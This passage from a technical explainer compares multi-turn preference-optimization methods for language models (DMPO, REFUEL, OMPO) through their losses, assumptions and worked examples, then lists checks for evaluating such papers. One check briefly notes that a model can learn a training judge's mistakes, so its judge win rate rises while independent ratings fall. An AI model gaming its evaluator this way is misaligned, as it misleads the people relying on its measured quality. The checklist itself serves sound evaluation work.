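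*SDPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method for social dialogue, criticises the division by length. It argues that DMPO applies the Bradley–Terry model incorrectly and never explains why the normalisation is allowed or what it does. Dividing by length can change which conversation scores higher. Six turns with a reward of 0.2 each have a higher total than three turns with a reward of 0.3 each (1.2 against 0.9), but a lower average. DMPO's model of the preferences is wrong for tasks where a longer conversation is worth having.

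Shi, Yuan and colleagues report that DMPO outperformed the alternatives on three benchmarks, which involve shopping on a simulated website, elementary science experiments and household tasks in a text world. All three give a final score, so they can't test how the method handles circular preferences.

### REFUEL: comparing two futures

REFUEL, the method in *Regressing the Relative Future*, is closer to practical OMPO. The current model plays a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn $h$, writes two answers there, $y$ and $y'$, and continues each to the end. A reward model scores the two finished conversations. The new policy minimises the average of

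$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s_h)}\right] - \big[r(s_{H+1}) - r(s'_{H+1})\big]\right)^2.$$

With $\eta = 1$ and final scores of 2.0 and 1.4, the target is 0.6, so the odds of the better answer over the worse one rise by 82%. Both answers have the same history, so they share a normalising term, which cancels exactly. OMPO could use the same cancellation with its best and worst answers and drop the tuned constant. But the loss would then fix only the difference between the two log-ratios, so both answers could become less likely without increasing the loss.

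REFUEL credits early answers for what follows, and it trains on conversation histories from the current model. But it assumes that a single number can measure how good a finished conversation is. The table summarises the differences.

| | Practical OMPO | DMPO | REFUEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Win rates from a judge | Pairs of finished conversations | Scores of finished conversations |
| Assumption about preferences | None, but opponents share the same history | Bradley–Terry on length-adjusted scores | One score per conversation |
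| New conversations | Every round | None | Every round |
| Normalising term | Tuned constant | Cancels after dividing by length | Cancels exactly |
| Later turns | No weight in the main conversation trial | Count through the whole trajectory | Count through the final score |

A method that drops the score assumption isn't necessarily more robust, because the way it samples can lose the benefit of allowing general preferences in its loss. If we fit scores to the running example with all pairs equally common, AC ranks first, B second and AD third. REFUEL would then learn to always play AC, which AD beats 70% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.2. Practical OMPO with complete continuations ends at B, with an exploitability of 0.4. In this example, the same-history shortcut raises exploitability by more than the game formulation lowers it. Other preference tables could make OMPO the less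 exploitable of the two.

### Checks for claims of this kind

Papers on multi-turn alignment usually combine a theorem with a table of benchmark scores. The following checks help readers judge how much one supports the other.

- Look for the discount factor and the scoring rule in the appendix. If later turns have no weight, the trial tests single-turn training on conversation data, whatever the title says.

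- Find out who wrote the user's messages. Scripted messages can't reward a clarifying question. A simulated user can, although the model may then learn that simulator's habits.

- Count circles in the judge's preferences. Five answers to one request contain ten groups of three, so the training data already hold the evidence. A judge that decided every comparison by tossing a coin would produce a circle in 25% of the groups. If circles are very rare, a score-based method loses little. If the rate is near 25%, the judge may just be guessing, so ask it again to see whether the same circles return.

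- Try to beat the final model. Freeze it, train a new model only to win against it, and subtract 50% from the new model's win rate. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, the quantity in the theorems. An average rating from 1 to 10 doesn't measure it. Playing the final model against every earlier round is a cheaper test that can reveal circling.

- Compare methods at equal cost. At each history, MPO needs ten comparisons among five answers, and OMPO needs another ten with the previous model's answers. Giving MPO seven answers would bring it to 21 comparisons, a fairer baseline for OMPO than five answers.

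- Ask for several training runs with different random seeds, and compare the claimed gain with the spread between them. A confidence interval over test questions doesn't include this variation.

- Use a different judge for training, for choosing the final model and for testing. If the training judge's win rate keeps rising while an independent rating falls, the model is learning the judge's mistakes.
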